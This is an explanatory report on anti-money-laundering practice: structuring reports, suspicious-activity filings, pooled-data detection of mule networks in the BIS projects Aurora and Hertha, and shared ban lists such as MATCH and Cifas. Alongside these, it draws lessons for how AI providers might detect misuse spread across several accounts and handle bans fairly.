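Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa, lost nearly $33,000 this way in 2013. She told The New York Times that her mother had advised her to keep deposits below $10,000 to save the bank paperwork. The same year, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized more than $35,000 from the Dehko family, who owned a grocery store in Michigan. Their insurance covered cash losses only up to $10,000, so they had good reason to deposit their cash before it exceeded that amount. The government returned the money in both cases.

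The Dehkos' deposits looked like structuring but had another explanation. Hinders, by her own account, did mean to avoid the reports, but she had earned the money lawfully and was not hiding a crime. A more accurate detector would help the Dehkos but not Hinders, because the law punishes people for deliberately avoiding the reports even when their money is lawful.

In 2017, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, examined a sample of structuring forfeitures and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten. If the aim was to take money from criminals, the precision was very poor, even though human investigators had looked at the cases first.

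The IRS announced in October 2014 that it would stop seizing legally earned money for structuring except in exceptional circumstances. Congress wrote a similar limit into law in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, which lets the IRS seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or someone structured it to conceal another crime. Owners can ask for a prompt court hearing after a seizure. The act didn't repeal the offence, so prosecutors can still charge a person with structuring lawful money.

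### Suspicious activity reports and deposits near the threshold

In 1992 Congress authorised a second kind of report, the suspicious activity report, which depends on the bank's judgement as well as the amount. A bank must file one on a transaction of at least $5,000 if, for example, it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed the transaction to evade a cash report. The $5,000 can be the total of several transactions. Staff can therefore consider a pattern over several weeks, or a customer who cancels a large deposit on hearing about the form and comes back with part of the money.

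The two reports complement each other. Officials at most of the law enforcement agencies GAO interviewed said criminals know about the $10,000 threshold and change their behaviour to avoid it, and many said this makes them easier to catch in other ways. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring a year from 2019 to 2023. But bankers said some customers split a transaction simply because they are uncomfortable giving personal information, and the bank has to report them too.

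In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and four other regulators told banks that a transaction near $10,000, or a series of them, is not enough by itself to require a suspicious activity report. The bank also needs reason to think the customer is trying to evade the cash report. A petrol station that deposits its takings of about $9,000 every evening, for example, would produce such a series without trying to evade anything. The regulators added that banks don't have to write down why they decided not to file, or carry out a separate review after each report to see whether the activity has continued.

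The guidance addressed banks' habit of filing reports just to be safe. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, John Hurley, the Treasury official responsible for financial crime, called the time and expense spent on structuring reports about legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary. The guidance did not change the law, and banks are still supposed to look for structuring.

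The economist Előd Takáts explained this habit in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). A bank risks a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal, but loses little by reporting an innocent one. If the fines are high enough, the bank reports almost everything, and investigators can no longer tell which transactions it considers suspicious. In this model, raising the fines further makes the reports less useful. Takáts suggests lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

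### How many reports lead anywhere

The best figures on false alerts come from the banks. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a report by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks, surveyed 19 institutions. They reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of these reports led to further questions from law enforcement. If that rate held for all 19, investigators followed up on about 1 alert in 600. The rest were not necessarily false, since an investigator can use a report without contacting the bank, and some criminal transactions lead to no follow-up.

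Europe's figures are a little higher. Europol, the European Union's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities further investigated about 10% of suspicious transaction reports.

Financial institutions filed more than 167 million cash reports from 2014 to 2023, and GAO found that law enforcement had opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's online portal by the end of 2023. A broader count for 2023 alone, which included several agencies' own systems, came to less than 3%.

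These percentages are only a rough guide to usefulness. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once without reading them, or read the main details in a list of search results without leaving a record. Investigators opened 52% of the reports that named more than 50 parties, compared with 2.3% of all reports, but GAO warns that this may only be because reports with more names match more searches.

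A low share is also what one would expect from a database, since nobody can know in advance which name an investigator will need. A better test is what would happen without the cash reports. An estimated 90% of agencies could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% said they could have done so about as efficiently. That suggests many cash reports add little, although the alternative would have been slower for about a quarter of agencies.

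Only 13% of agencies track their use of cash reports, and of the 23 that described how, two measured results. One exception is IRS Criminal Investigation, the tax agency's detective branch, which traced about 35 new cases a year to cash reports from 2020 to 2022. Financial institutions were filing about 18 million reports a year, so that is roughly one new case per half million reports, not counting the older cases that the reports helped with. Credit unions, like banks, lack feedback on the reports they file, and their trade group, America's Credit Unions (2025), complains about it.

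### What the reports cost and how much money they recover

GAO used FinCEN's figures to calculate that a cash report costs about $3.40 to file. Three of the banks and credit unions it interviewed thought FinCEN's estimates reasonable, but others put the cost at $10 to $81, mainly because staff have to review the reports. At those rates, the 20.9 million reports of 2023 would have cost between about $70 million and $1.7 billion in total.

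Critics usually quote a much larger number. House Republicans who want higher thresholds say complying with the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind both reports, costs $59 billion a year, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Anthony (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, compares this cost with 28 million reports and 275 leads. This comparison overstates the case against the reports. About three quarters of all filings under the act are routine cash reports, which are not prompted by suspicion. The 275 leads are investigations by the IRS alone, as the Washington Examiner's *The Bank Secrecy Act is broken* shows, so they exclude other agencies' investigations and existing cases in which a report helped.

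Law enforcement agencies say the reports are useful in ways these counts don't measure. An estimated 76% of agencies told GAO that a higher cash threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime. Homeland Security investigators said it could become harder to prove that a suspect knew about the threshold. IRS Criminal Investigation disputed GAO's conclusion that the Treasury could raise the threshold without making the reports less valuable. However, investigators get the reports free while banks and their customers bear the cost, so one would expect investigators to want more of them. About half the agencies thought a lower threshold would help them.

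The amounts recovered are small compared with estimates of criminal income. Europol's *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) estimated that authorities in the European Union froze or seized 2.2% of criminal proceeds from 2010 to 2014 and eventually confiscated 1.1%. Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), put the worldwide effect on criminal finances at less than 0.1% and the cost of compliance at more than a hundred times the money recovered. Both papers' figures rest on guesses about how much criminals earn, and neither paper's figures include crimes deterred because the money would have been hard to use.

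Recovery works better when a victim reports the fraud. A FinCEN programme has helped intercept nearly $2 billion stolen from 5,790 American victims of online fraud since 2015, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2026). That is still a small share of the losses, since consumers reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025 alone.

### What carries over to AI accounts

An AI company can keep its per-user threshold secret and change it without asking Congress. But users can learn something about the threshold from which requests the model refuses and which accounts the company bans. Secrecy therefore makes it harder for users to split their activity to stay under the threshold, but doesn't prevent them from doing so. Experience with cash suggests the company should also look for the splitting itself, as banks do when they report structuring.

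An AI provider that treated everyone with a second account as malicious would repeat the problem that Carole Hinders and the Dehkos ran into, punishing many people for avoiding scrutiny when they had nothing serious to hide. People open second accounts to separate work from private life, to get around a usage limit, or to keep one company from having all their conversations in one place. The 2019 reform offers a reasonable rule for bans. Several accounts can justify a closer look, but the provider should have some evidence of harmful use before it imposes the heaviest penalty.

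Aggregation will be harder for AI companies than for banks. A bank must verify its customers' identities, and it still struggles with shared accounts, common owners and employees who carry the cash. A provider that knows an account only by an email address and a payment card may be unable to tell that two accounts have the same owner. If it wrongly links two strangers' accounts, it may add up their innocent activity and conclude that one person is dangerous.

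AI companies could avoid one of the cash system's mistakes by recording outcomes from the start. The number of accounts banned doesn't measure accuracy any better than the number of reports opened does. A provider would learn more by tracking which bans it reversed on appeal and which warnings led other companies to find related abuse.

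## Mule accounts: what banks find when they pool their data

A bank can often detect structuring by adding up one customer's deposits. Criminal money is much harder to detect when it moves through different people's accounts at different banks. Investigators call someone whose account carries such money a money mule. Some mules know what they are doing and keep a share, while others have been tricked.

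Catching mules one at a time may not stop the people who recruit them. *S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed* (Sun, 2026) reports that Singapore opened more than 11,000 money laundering investigations in five years, most of them into low-level mule cases linked to online fraud. In its *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026), the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, concluded that this approach had limited impact on the foreign organisations behind the fraud. Finding the organisers usually requires following the money from one bank to the next.

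### Four banks and one chain of transfers

Suppose a fraudster tricks a man into sending $6,000 to Ana, a mule with an account at Bank A. The victim hasn't noticed yet. On Monday afternoon, Ana keeps $200 and sends $2,900 each to Ben at Bank B and Cara at Bank C. On Tuesday, Ben and Cara each keep $100 and send $2,800 to Dev at Bank D, who withdraws it all.

| Bank | What it can see | An innocent explanation |
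|---|---|---|
| A | Ana receives $6,000 and pays two people | She sold a car and paid her debts |
| B | Ben receives $2,900 and sends $2,800 | He was repaid a loan and paid his rent |
| C | Cara receives $2,900 and sends $2,800 | The same |
| D | Dev receives $2,800 from each of two people | He is collecting money for a shared holiday |

Each bank knows which account is on the other side of its customer's transfer, but can't see that account's other transfers. Bank D can see that Dev's money came from Ben and Cara, but not that both of them got it from Ana the day before. A graph of all the transfers, with a dot for each account and an arrow for each payment, shows the money splitting at Ana and coming together again at Dev within two days.

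Pooling the data reveals the pattern of payments, but even the full graph doesn't prove a crime. If a mother sends money to two children who share a flat, and each pays the same landlord, their payments form the same shape as a mule network's. A detector needs other evidence to tell the two apart.

### What a detector looks for in the graph

A useful measure is how much of the money entering an account leaves again, and how soon. Ben passed on $2,800 of $2,900, or 97%, within a day. Many people spend most of their salary within a month, but few send nearly all of it to one person the next morning. Rapid pass-through is more suspicious in a new account, or in one whose behaviour has just changed abruptly.

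A detector can also count the different accounts that pay into an account or receive money from it. A fan-in is a flow from many accounts to one, such as dozens of unrelated people paying one private individual, and a fan-out is the reverse. Other patterns include cycles, in which the money returns to where it started, and scatter-gather, the split and reunion in the example.

Shared devices can reveal links between accounts that the payments don't show. If someone logs in to Ben's and Cara's accounts from the same phone, one person may control both, though a couple may also share a phone. But with the accounts at different banks, neither bank would notice the shared phone unless they compared device records.

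A graph neural network, a kind of machine learning model, can combine all this. It starts with a description of each account, including its age and typical payments, then repeatedly updates each description using those of the accounts that sent money to or received money from that account. After one round, Dev's description contains information about Ben and Cara. After two, it also contains information about Ana. If the model has only Bank D's data, it can't get past the first round.

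### Project Aurora: one bank, one country or six countries

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, has tested how much pooling data helps to detect money laundering. *Project Aurora* (2023), from the BIS Innovation Hub, simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses that used 29 financial institutions in six countries. The simulation included launderers who moved money through layers of accounts and "smurfs" who deposited cash in amounts below the reporting threshold. No scheme lasted longer than 14 days.

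The researchers then ran the same detectors on three views of the data: each institution's own transactions, all the transactions in one country, and all those in the six countries together. They compared fixed rules, like those many banks use, with four machine learning models. The inputs included the number of different counterparties, how fast money moved and how close payments came to reporting thresholds.

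With a single institution's data, the rules found at most 25% of the launderers, and the machine learning models found more than twice as many. With data from all six countries, the graph neural network found about 80%. So a large part of the improvement came from replacing the rules with machine learning, which a bank can do without sharing data.

The same is true of false alarms. Suppose the rules produce 1,000 false alarms when each institution works alone. Going by the project's percentages, better models would cut that to about 600 with no sharing, and national pooling would remove more than half of the rest, leaving about 250. The project's headline result, three times as many launderers found and 80% fewer false alarms, comes from comparing pooled machine learning with single-bank rules, so it overstates what pooling adds by itself.

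### Pooling without showing everyone's payments

Pooling everyone's transactions would reveal a great deal about innocent people, so the Aurora team tested methods that hide some of the data from whoever analyses it.

They first tried *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Encrypting everything made the data too large to process, even on a system with up to 70 gigabytes of memory, so they used this encryption only for identifying details, such as account identifiers. For the payments they used *local differential privacy*, in which each bank adds random noise to its data before sharing it. Ana's $2,900 transfer might then appear in the pool as $2,870 or $2,940, which hides the exact amount but preserves the broad pattern.

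They also tried *federated learning*, in which the transactions never leave the bank or country. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into a shared model.

| Arrangement | Launderers found | Fall in false positives, compared with single-bank rules |
|---|---|---|
| One protected pool for each country | About 60% | Close to 80% |
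| One protected pool for all six countries | About 75% | About 80% |
| National pools that train a shared model | About 70% | Over 75% |
| No pool; institutions train a shared model | Slightly under 70% | About 40% |

The protected cross-border pool detected about 75% of the launderers, a relatively small drop from about 80% without the protection. Federated learning without a pool also detected many individual launderers, but it missed links between accounts and produced more false positives. In the four-bank example, it might help Bank B recognise accounts that behave like Ben's, but it would not show anyone that Ben's and Cara's money went to the same place.

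These methods reduce the privacy risk but do not remove it. Whoever holds the decryption key can recover the encrypted identities, and someone with outside information may be able to identify people in the noisy data. An attacker might also be able to reconstruct some of the original data from the model changes that participants share.

### Project Hertha: what a payment system adds

Aurora's comparison did not show how much a wider view would help banks that already have good detectors. *Project Hertha*, by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, measured this more directly, using a simulated year of retail payments modelled on the United Kingdom. The data covered 308 million transactions and 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks. The researchers added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. About 1% of accounts and 0.04% of transactions were criminal.

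Each bank could see everything its own customers did, including cash withdrawals and other payments outside the shared system. The payment system's operator could see transfers between all the banks, but only each one's time, amount and purpose, and coded identifiers for the sender and receiver. The operator calculated a risk score for each account and sent it to the account's bank, which decided whether to investigate.

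The researchers trained the main models on seven types of scheme from the first nine months and tested them on the last three months. They withheld the other three types from training to see whether the models could recognise types they had not seen. Every model flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts, so none could improve its result just by flagging more accounts.

| Criminal accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the system's scores |
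|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of scheme | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All schemes | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The project reports the overall gain as 12%, which is the relative increase from 44% to 49%. Because the models flagged about as many accounts as there were criminal ones, each extra criminal account found meant one fewer innocent account flagged. Out of 10,000 accounts, 100 would be criminal. Banks alone would flag 44 of those and 56 innocent accounts. With the system's scores, they would flag 49 criminal accounts and 51 innocent ones, which would lower the false positive rate from about 0.57% to 0.52%.

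This is a modest gain for a system that would process a whole country's payments. The gain was larger for schemes that used many accounts at many banks, and detection accuracy doubled for some of them. The system's scores helped much less with schemes that used few accounts or combined transfers with cash. Relying on the score alone worked worse than ignoring it. Banks did best when they trained their own models on past investigations to learn when to rely on the score.

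The operator could also flag fewer accounts and be right more often. When it flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, or 0.2%, 5% of them were innocent, compared with 73% when it flagged enough accounts to catch 51% of the criminal ones. Flagging only the riskiest accounts would suit a bank with few investigators, but it would miss most of the criminals.

The most worrying result for AI providers is that detection was much worse without confirmed cases to train on. Using the payment system's data, a model trained on confirmed cases found 39% of criminal accounts. A model that looked for unusual behaviour without any confirmed examples found 6%, and more than nine in ten of the accounts it flagged were innocent. AI providers have few confirmed cases of distributed misuse, so a detector that looks for unusual groups of accounts could have a similar problem.

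### What simulated launderers can't show

The researchers had good reason to use synthetic data. Most real laundering goes undetected, so they could calculate the share of launderers that a detector found only in data where they had simulated the launderers.

That also limits what the results mean. If researchers create schemes that cross several banks, a detector with data from several banks will naturally do better. Real launderers may use patterns the designers didn't think of, and would probably change their behaviour once they learned about the new system. Aurora assumed that laundering patterns stayed the same over time and that every bank recorded complete data in the same format. Hertha made its test harder by withholding some types of scheme from training, but its designers had still invented those schemes. It also left out business accounts, which launderers can use.

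The comparison between views is therefore more informative than the detection rates. Hertha's result is a reason to expect pooling to help somewhat even when banks already use machine learning. It doesn't show that a real system would find half of all criminal accounts, or that only about half of the accounts it flagged would be innocent.

A trial with real payments could answer some of these questions. In May 2026, Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), announced one that combines data from five banks to detect scams. The trial uses past transactions, which the participants will delete afterwards, according to *MAS collaborates with banking industry to harness artificial intelligence* (Monetary Authority of Singapore, 2026). It also uses hashing, a one-way process that replaces a piece of data with a generated value. If banks hash account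 numbers in the same way, an analyst can see that two records concern the same account without seeing the number. MAS will begin a study for an industry-wide system early in 2027, according to *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks* (Zaidi, 2026).

### What the law lets banks share

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in 2001, lets banks registered with FinCEN share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Sharing is voluntary, and banks that follow the conditions are protected from lawsuits over it. Bank D could ask Bank B where Ben's money came from, learn about Ana and then contact Bank A. But it would first need a reason to suspect Dev, and in the example it has none.

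Singapore's platform, COSMIC, has a similar limitation. Since April 2024, six major banks have used it to exchange information about customers who may be misusing companies or trade finance, or financing weapons proliferation, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime* (2026). A bank can share information only if the customer shows several warning signs and meets set thresholds, according to Rahmat Lim's law firm summary, *Bill passed to establish platform for financial institutions to share information*. This protects innocent customers, but it also means COSMIC works best when at least one bank already has a substantial part of the evidence.

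In COSMIC's first year, banks filed 461 additional suspicious transaction reports involving S$1.6 billion (about US$1.2 billion), closed 1,152 suspicious accounts and put 91 other customers under closer monitoring, according to FATF. Sun adds that the platform led to the detection of two suspicious networks. The figures show that banks acted on the information, but they don't measure how often the banks were right, since a bank can close an account without proving that its owner did anything wrong. The Edge Singapore quotes advice that banks should not end a customer relationship based solely on information from COSMIC.

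MAS plans to add more banks and types of crime within two years while trying to avoid needless account closures, according to Fintech News Singapore. In September 2026, Singapore passed a separate law that lets police order banks to share information and disable accounts used for scams. CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026) reports that members of parliament raised concerns about innocent people losing access to their accounts.

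Dutch banks attempted something closer to Aurora. ABN Amro, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to look for patterns that no single bank could see, according to Finextra's *Dutch banks to create AML transaction monitoring utility*. In a pilot, they pooled a year of transactions, according to ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring*. A system like this could find the four-bank chain even if nobody had suspected Ana, Ben, Cara or Dev.

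TMNL's legal basis was uncertain from the start. When the banks founded it in July 2020, they expected Dutch law to change to permit collective monitoring, according to Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020). Loyens & Loeff's *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch draft action plan* explains that existing law did not allow such monitoring and that the banks would have to wait for new European Union rules instead.

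Those rules were narrower than TMNL needed. They allow joint monitoring only for high-risk customers, and supervisors must check the arrangement in advance, according to Privacy-Web's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken*. This restriction protects most people's privacy, but a mule with an ordinary job and a clean record may not count as high-risk until a bank has noticed the laundering. If banks leave out low-risk accounts, they could miss the ones that connect the rest of a laundering chain.

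In July 2024, the banks decided to wind TMNL down because its model was incompatible with the regulation (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). The Dutch financial intelligence unit, which receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions, thought the decision seemed premature (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Dutch FIU laments 'premature' wind down of TMNL*). The consultancy Projective Group thinks the EU rules may leave room for other forms of data sharing (*EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert*, 2025).

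### What pooling needs

Banks need matching identifiers to join their records. A transfer provides them because both banks record the same two account numbers, and the banks can hash those numbers to hide them while preserving the match. AI accounts have no equivalent, because someone can copy an answer from one account and paste it into another, even at a different company, without creating a record that connects the two. A provider has to infer the links instead.

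Banks also need legal permission to share data before they know who is guilty. Section 314(b) and COSMIC mainly help a bank follow up a suspicion it already has, but when misuse is spread across several companies, each may have too little evidence to suspect anyone. Pooling all the data would solve that problem but expose far more about innocent people, especially if the data were conversations with an AI model rather than payment amounts.

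Finally, someone has to be able to see the whole network. A payment system's operator already handles transfers between many banks, so it can look for chains without asking each bank for its records. An AI provider can compare accounts on its own service, but no company can do this across all AI services. Providers can warn each other about accounts they already suspect, but an actor who keeps a few harmless-looking accounts at each of several companies may never give any of them a reason to send a warning.

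## Shared ban lists: how banks exclude customers and correct mistakes

When a bank closes a money mule's account, the mule can apply to another bank. Shared ban lists are meant to prevent this. A firm that drops a customer records the name and the reason, and other firms check the list before accepting a new customer. Mastercard runs such a list of merchants, and the non-profit Cifas runs one used by British banks and other businesses. In the United States, private agencies keep files on people who have had trouble with a bank account.

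### Mastercard's list of terminated merchants

An online shop needs an acquirer to take card payments, so a shop that every acquirer refused would probably have to close. Acquirers check applicants against the Mastercard Alert To Control High-risk Merchants system, or MATCH, which Mastercard now calls MATCH Pro. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) requires acquirers to use it. Payment facilitators and some other processors can also use it with Mastercard's approval.

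When either an acquirer or a merchant ends their relationship, the acquirer must list the merchant within five days if it has "reason to believe" that one of eleven conditions applies. A merchant therefore can't avoid the list by leaving first. The conditions include illegal transactions, excessive chargebacks and processing another business's sales. They also include insolvency and failure to meet the card industry's data security standard, so a bankrupt merchant can appear on the same list as a fraudster, under a different reason code.

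"Reason to believe" is a low standard, and acquirers have an incentive to list merchants when in doubt. An acquirer that fails to list a merchant may be penalised by Mastercard and may lose a dispute with the next acquirer that takes the merchant on. Takáts described a similar incentive for banks to report too many transactions as suspicious. Mastercard discourages wrongful listings to some extent by threatening to penalise acquirers that leave errors uncorrected or threaten to list merchants to collect debts.

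Even a numerical condition can be unclear. In the February 2025 edition, a merchant has excessive chargebacks if its chargebacks over three months exceed 1.5% of its sales "in that month" and total at least $5,000. Suppose a shop makes 1,000 Mastercard sales and has six $300 chargebacks each month. Over three months, it has 18 chargebacks worth $5,400. They are 0.6% of three months' sales but 1.8% of one month's, so whether the shop belongs on the list depends on how the acquirer reads the rule. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, reports that Mastercard has clarified the threshold after inconsistent interpretations. The magazine expects more merchants to challenge their listings.

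MATCH also does a simple form of account linking. An entry can name up to five owners, which makes it harder for a banned owner to return with a new company. A search returns a possible match if one detail agrees, such as an owner's full name, phone number or email address. It also matches names that sound alike or differ by a typing error, such as Lee, Li and Leigh. This catches people who change a letter or two, but it also matches unrelated people, so the acquirer has to confirm that it has the right person. If another acquirer lists the merchant within a year of the search, the system alerts the acquirer that searched.

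An acquirer may still accept a listed merchant, so a listing isn't a formal ban. The system deletes entries after five years. Mastercard removes an entry earlier only if the firm that made it reports a mistake, or if a merchant listed for poor data security has since met the standard. The acquirer must tell the merchant who listed it and why, and must answer a removal request within 30 days. But a merchant that thinks its listing is wrong generally has to persuade the firm that made it.

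### The UK's National Fraud Database

Cifas has nearly 800 members in banking, retail, insurance, telecoms and other industries. A member can search its National Fraud Database only if it also contributes cases. Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* sets a higher standard than MATCH does. A member that files a case against someone needs:

- reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime;
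- clear, relevant and rigorous evidence;
- conduct that fits one of Cifas' defined types of case;
- in most cases, a decision to refuse or withdraw a product because of the fraud.

The last requirement stops a bank from warning others about a customer it is happy to keep. The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. Its decision about a Halifax customer, *DRN 3619227*, explains that a member doesn't need a conviction or proof of fraud. In another decision, the service says the evidence should be good enough to take to the police.

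An entry, usually called a marker, can last up to six years and affect applications for credit, bank accounts, insurance and some jobs, according to the law firm Setfords' *A guide to Cifas marker removal* (2022). Many people discover theirs only when a lender turns them down, because the firm that filed it doesn't have to tell them. Cifas requires members to give customers a general notice about how their data may be used, but few people are likely to remember it years later.

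Cifas also records victims, so that members take extra care when someone applies in a victim's name. It keeps these entries separate from those about suspects, and an entry for a victim of impersonation lasts 13 months. Because the database covers both victims and suspects, its totals are easy to misread. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) reports more than 444,000 cases in 2025, the highest number yet. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports more than 220,000 in the first half of 2026. Nearly 130,000 of those were identity fraud and nearly 40,000 were account takeovers, so in about three quarters of cases a criminal was using someone else's details or account.

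In mule cases, members are more likely to name the account holder as a suspect. They recorded more than 13,000 of these cases in the same six months, 69% more than a year earlier. People under 21 accounted for 17% of the cases, and a six-year marker could stay on their records through most of their twenties.

### A disputed payment of £140

To challenge a marker, a person first asks Cifas for a free copy of the data it holds about them, then complains to the firm that filed the marker. If the firm refuses to remove the marker, Cifas will review the case. The ombudsman can also consider a complaint against a financial firm.

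The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6164429* shows that one disputed payment can lead to a marker. In July 2025 an 18-year-old, called Mr A in the decision, opened an account with the online bank Zopa to sell tickets. The next day he received £140, and the sender disputed the payment almost immediately. Mr A had already spent the money. Zopa closed the account, filed a marker with Cifas and refused to remove it when he asked, so he went to the ombudsman. An investigator initially thought the dispute might be a disagreement between a buyer and a seller.

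A mule would also receive a disputed payment in a new account and spend it at once. To tell the difference, someone has to find out whether the tickets existed and reached the buyer. According to *Fraud markers*, the Financial Ombudsman Service asks a bank for any fraud reports from other banks and for its reasons for thinking the customer took part, "rather than just an innocent party". It is hard to see how the bank can give those reasons if its only evidence is the payment pattern.

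*Locked out*, by the consumer organisation Which?, describes another case, in which a bank marked a man as a fraudster without considering whether he was a victim of attempted identity theft or fraud. The bank paid him £100 in compensation, a small sum for a mistake that can stop someone from getting a bank account or a loan.

Customers can hardly rebut an accusation they don't know. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5623832*, a woman says she can't offer evidence because she doesn't know why the firm filed the marker. The data request helps, but only once a customer knows the marker exists.

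Nobody knows what share of markers are wrong. The Financial Ombudsman Service says it hears from thousands of people unhappy about a marker. Which? reports that the ombudsman found in the customer's favour in about 31% of Cifas-related complaints, and that the number of complaints had fallen over five years. The 31% can't be read as the database's error rate, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to go to the ombudsman, which would make the figure too high, and people who never learn about their markers aren't counted.

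### American account-screening agencies

ChexSystems and Early Warning Services collect reports from banks about past customers and sell them to banks considering new applicants. *Denied bank account*, a guide from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), explains that ordinary credit reports usually leave this information out. The two companies' files can include suspected fraud, but also unpaid overdrafts and returned cheques. Someone who forgot to repay an $80 overdraft can therefore have trouble opening an account at another bank.

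The CFE Fund (2016), a non-profit that works on access to banking, found that more than 80% of US banks used these reports to decide whether to open an account. It concluded that a system meant to warn about fraud had become a substantial barrier to having a bank account. According to the consumer website WealthVieu's *Early Warning Services*, ChexSystems keeps negative information for up to five years and Early Warning Services keeps it for up to seven.

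US banks can report a customer without meeting anything like Cifas' four-part test, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives the customer rights afterwards. CFPB's *Why was I denied a checking account?* explains that a bank that refuses someone because of a report must send a notice naming the agency that provided it. The person can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors in writing. Both the agency and the bank that supplied the information must investigate and correct mistakes. National Consumer Law Center's *Introduction to Account Screening* adds that the supplying bank must tell the agency when a customer disputes an item.

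The American notice is an advantage over the British system because people learn about the list when it harms them. But in Britain an ombudsman can review the evidence independently, whereas an American whose bank investigates and stands by its report may have to sue to get a ruling from anyone else.

### Account closures and the right to a reason

A bank can close an account without putting the customer on any list, and in Britain this has become far more common. *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026), from the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, shows that in 2024/25 banks ended 453,230 customer relationships mainly because of financial crime, up from 45,091 in 2016/17. The increase doesn't show whether banks have become better at finding criminals or quicker to drop customers they are unsure about.

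Few of these customers complain to the ombudsman. It received almost 3,900 complaints about account closures in the year to April 2024, according to Today in the Markets' *‘Debanking’ complaints to UK financial ombudsman surge*. Those complaints covered closures for any reason, yet there was still less than one for every hundred relationships that banks ended over financial crime that year. The ombudsman ruled for the customer in 36% of cases. Complaints from businesses rose by 81% to 666, Grampian Online's *Debanking complaints surge 44% as businesses hit by account closures* reports.

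The politician Nigel Farage drew attention to account closures in 2023, when he accused the private bank Coutts of closing his account over his political views. The government later changed the rules for contracts made on or after 28 April 2026. Under these contracts, a bank or other payment firm must normally give 90 days' notice, up from two months. It must also explain how to complain and give reasons specific enough for the customer to understand the decision. Older contracts remain under the old rules, which don't require reasons. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) puts the cost to firms at £76.1 million over ten years.

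The exceptions matter most to people whom a bank suspects of fraud. A firm can depart from the requirements if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime, or if the customer gave false information and the firm would have refused the account had it known the truth. The Treasury's first draft required the firm to *believe* there had been a serious crime, but the industry objected that this would be too hard to show. DLA Piper's *Terminating payment services* (2025) points out that the rules make no exception for a bank's worries about its reputation, so they protect someone like Farage better than someone like Mr A.

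In the United States, the debate has been more about banks' motives than about notice. In August 2025 President Trump directed federal regulators, by executive order, to stop using "reputation risk" as a reason to criticise banks, and to look for banks that had dropped customers over their politics or religion. The order did not give customers a right to notice or reasons. That October, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed a rule to write the instruction on reputation risk into their regulations.

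### Why a bank may have to stay silent

US law forbids banks to reveal suspicious activity reports because a customer who learned of one could move the money or destroy records before investigators arrived. British law has a similar offence, called tipping off. In HM Treasury's *Payment service contract termination rule changes*, the government therefore promised banks some flexibility to withhold notice or reasons where giving them would break another law.

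The secrecy also affects customers whom no bank has reported. If a bank gave a full explanation to every customer it dropped except those it had reported, a customer who got no explanation could work out that there was a report. The simplest way for the bank to avoid this is to tell all the customers it drops very little.

Banks sometimes withhold more than this justifies. The American rule protects the report and anything that would reveal it, but not the underlying transactions. For example, a bank can usually tell a customer that it closed their account because they didn't supply proof of income. The need for secrecy also fades once an investigation is over, but a marker can remain for years.

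### What sharing does to good and bad decisions

As a hypothetical example, suppose a million people each have accounts at the same three banks, and 1,000 of them are fraudsters. Each bank detects half of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 honest customers. The banks make their mistakes independently. If they share a list, a flag at any one bank closes a person's accounts at all three.

| Who loses all three accounts | No sharing | Shared list |
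|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters (of 1,000) | 125 | 875 |
| Honest customers (of 999,000) | Almost certainly none | About 2,990 |

When banks share ban lists, seven out of eight fraudsters lose all their accounts, whereas most would otherwise keep at least one. This is the main argument for sharing. About 2,990 honest people are wrongly flagged by some bank whether or not the banks share, but sharing leaves them with no accounts, when nearly all of them would otherwise keep two. Real banks use similar data and software, so their mistakes are not independent, and some honest people would lose several accounts even without a shared list.

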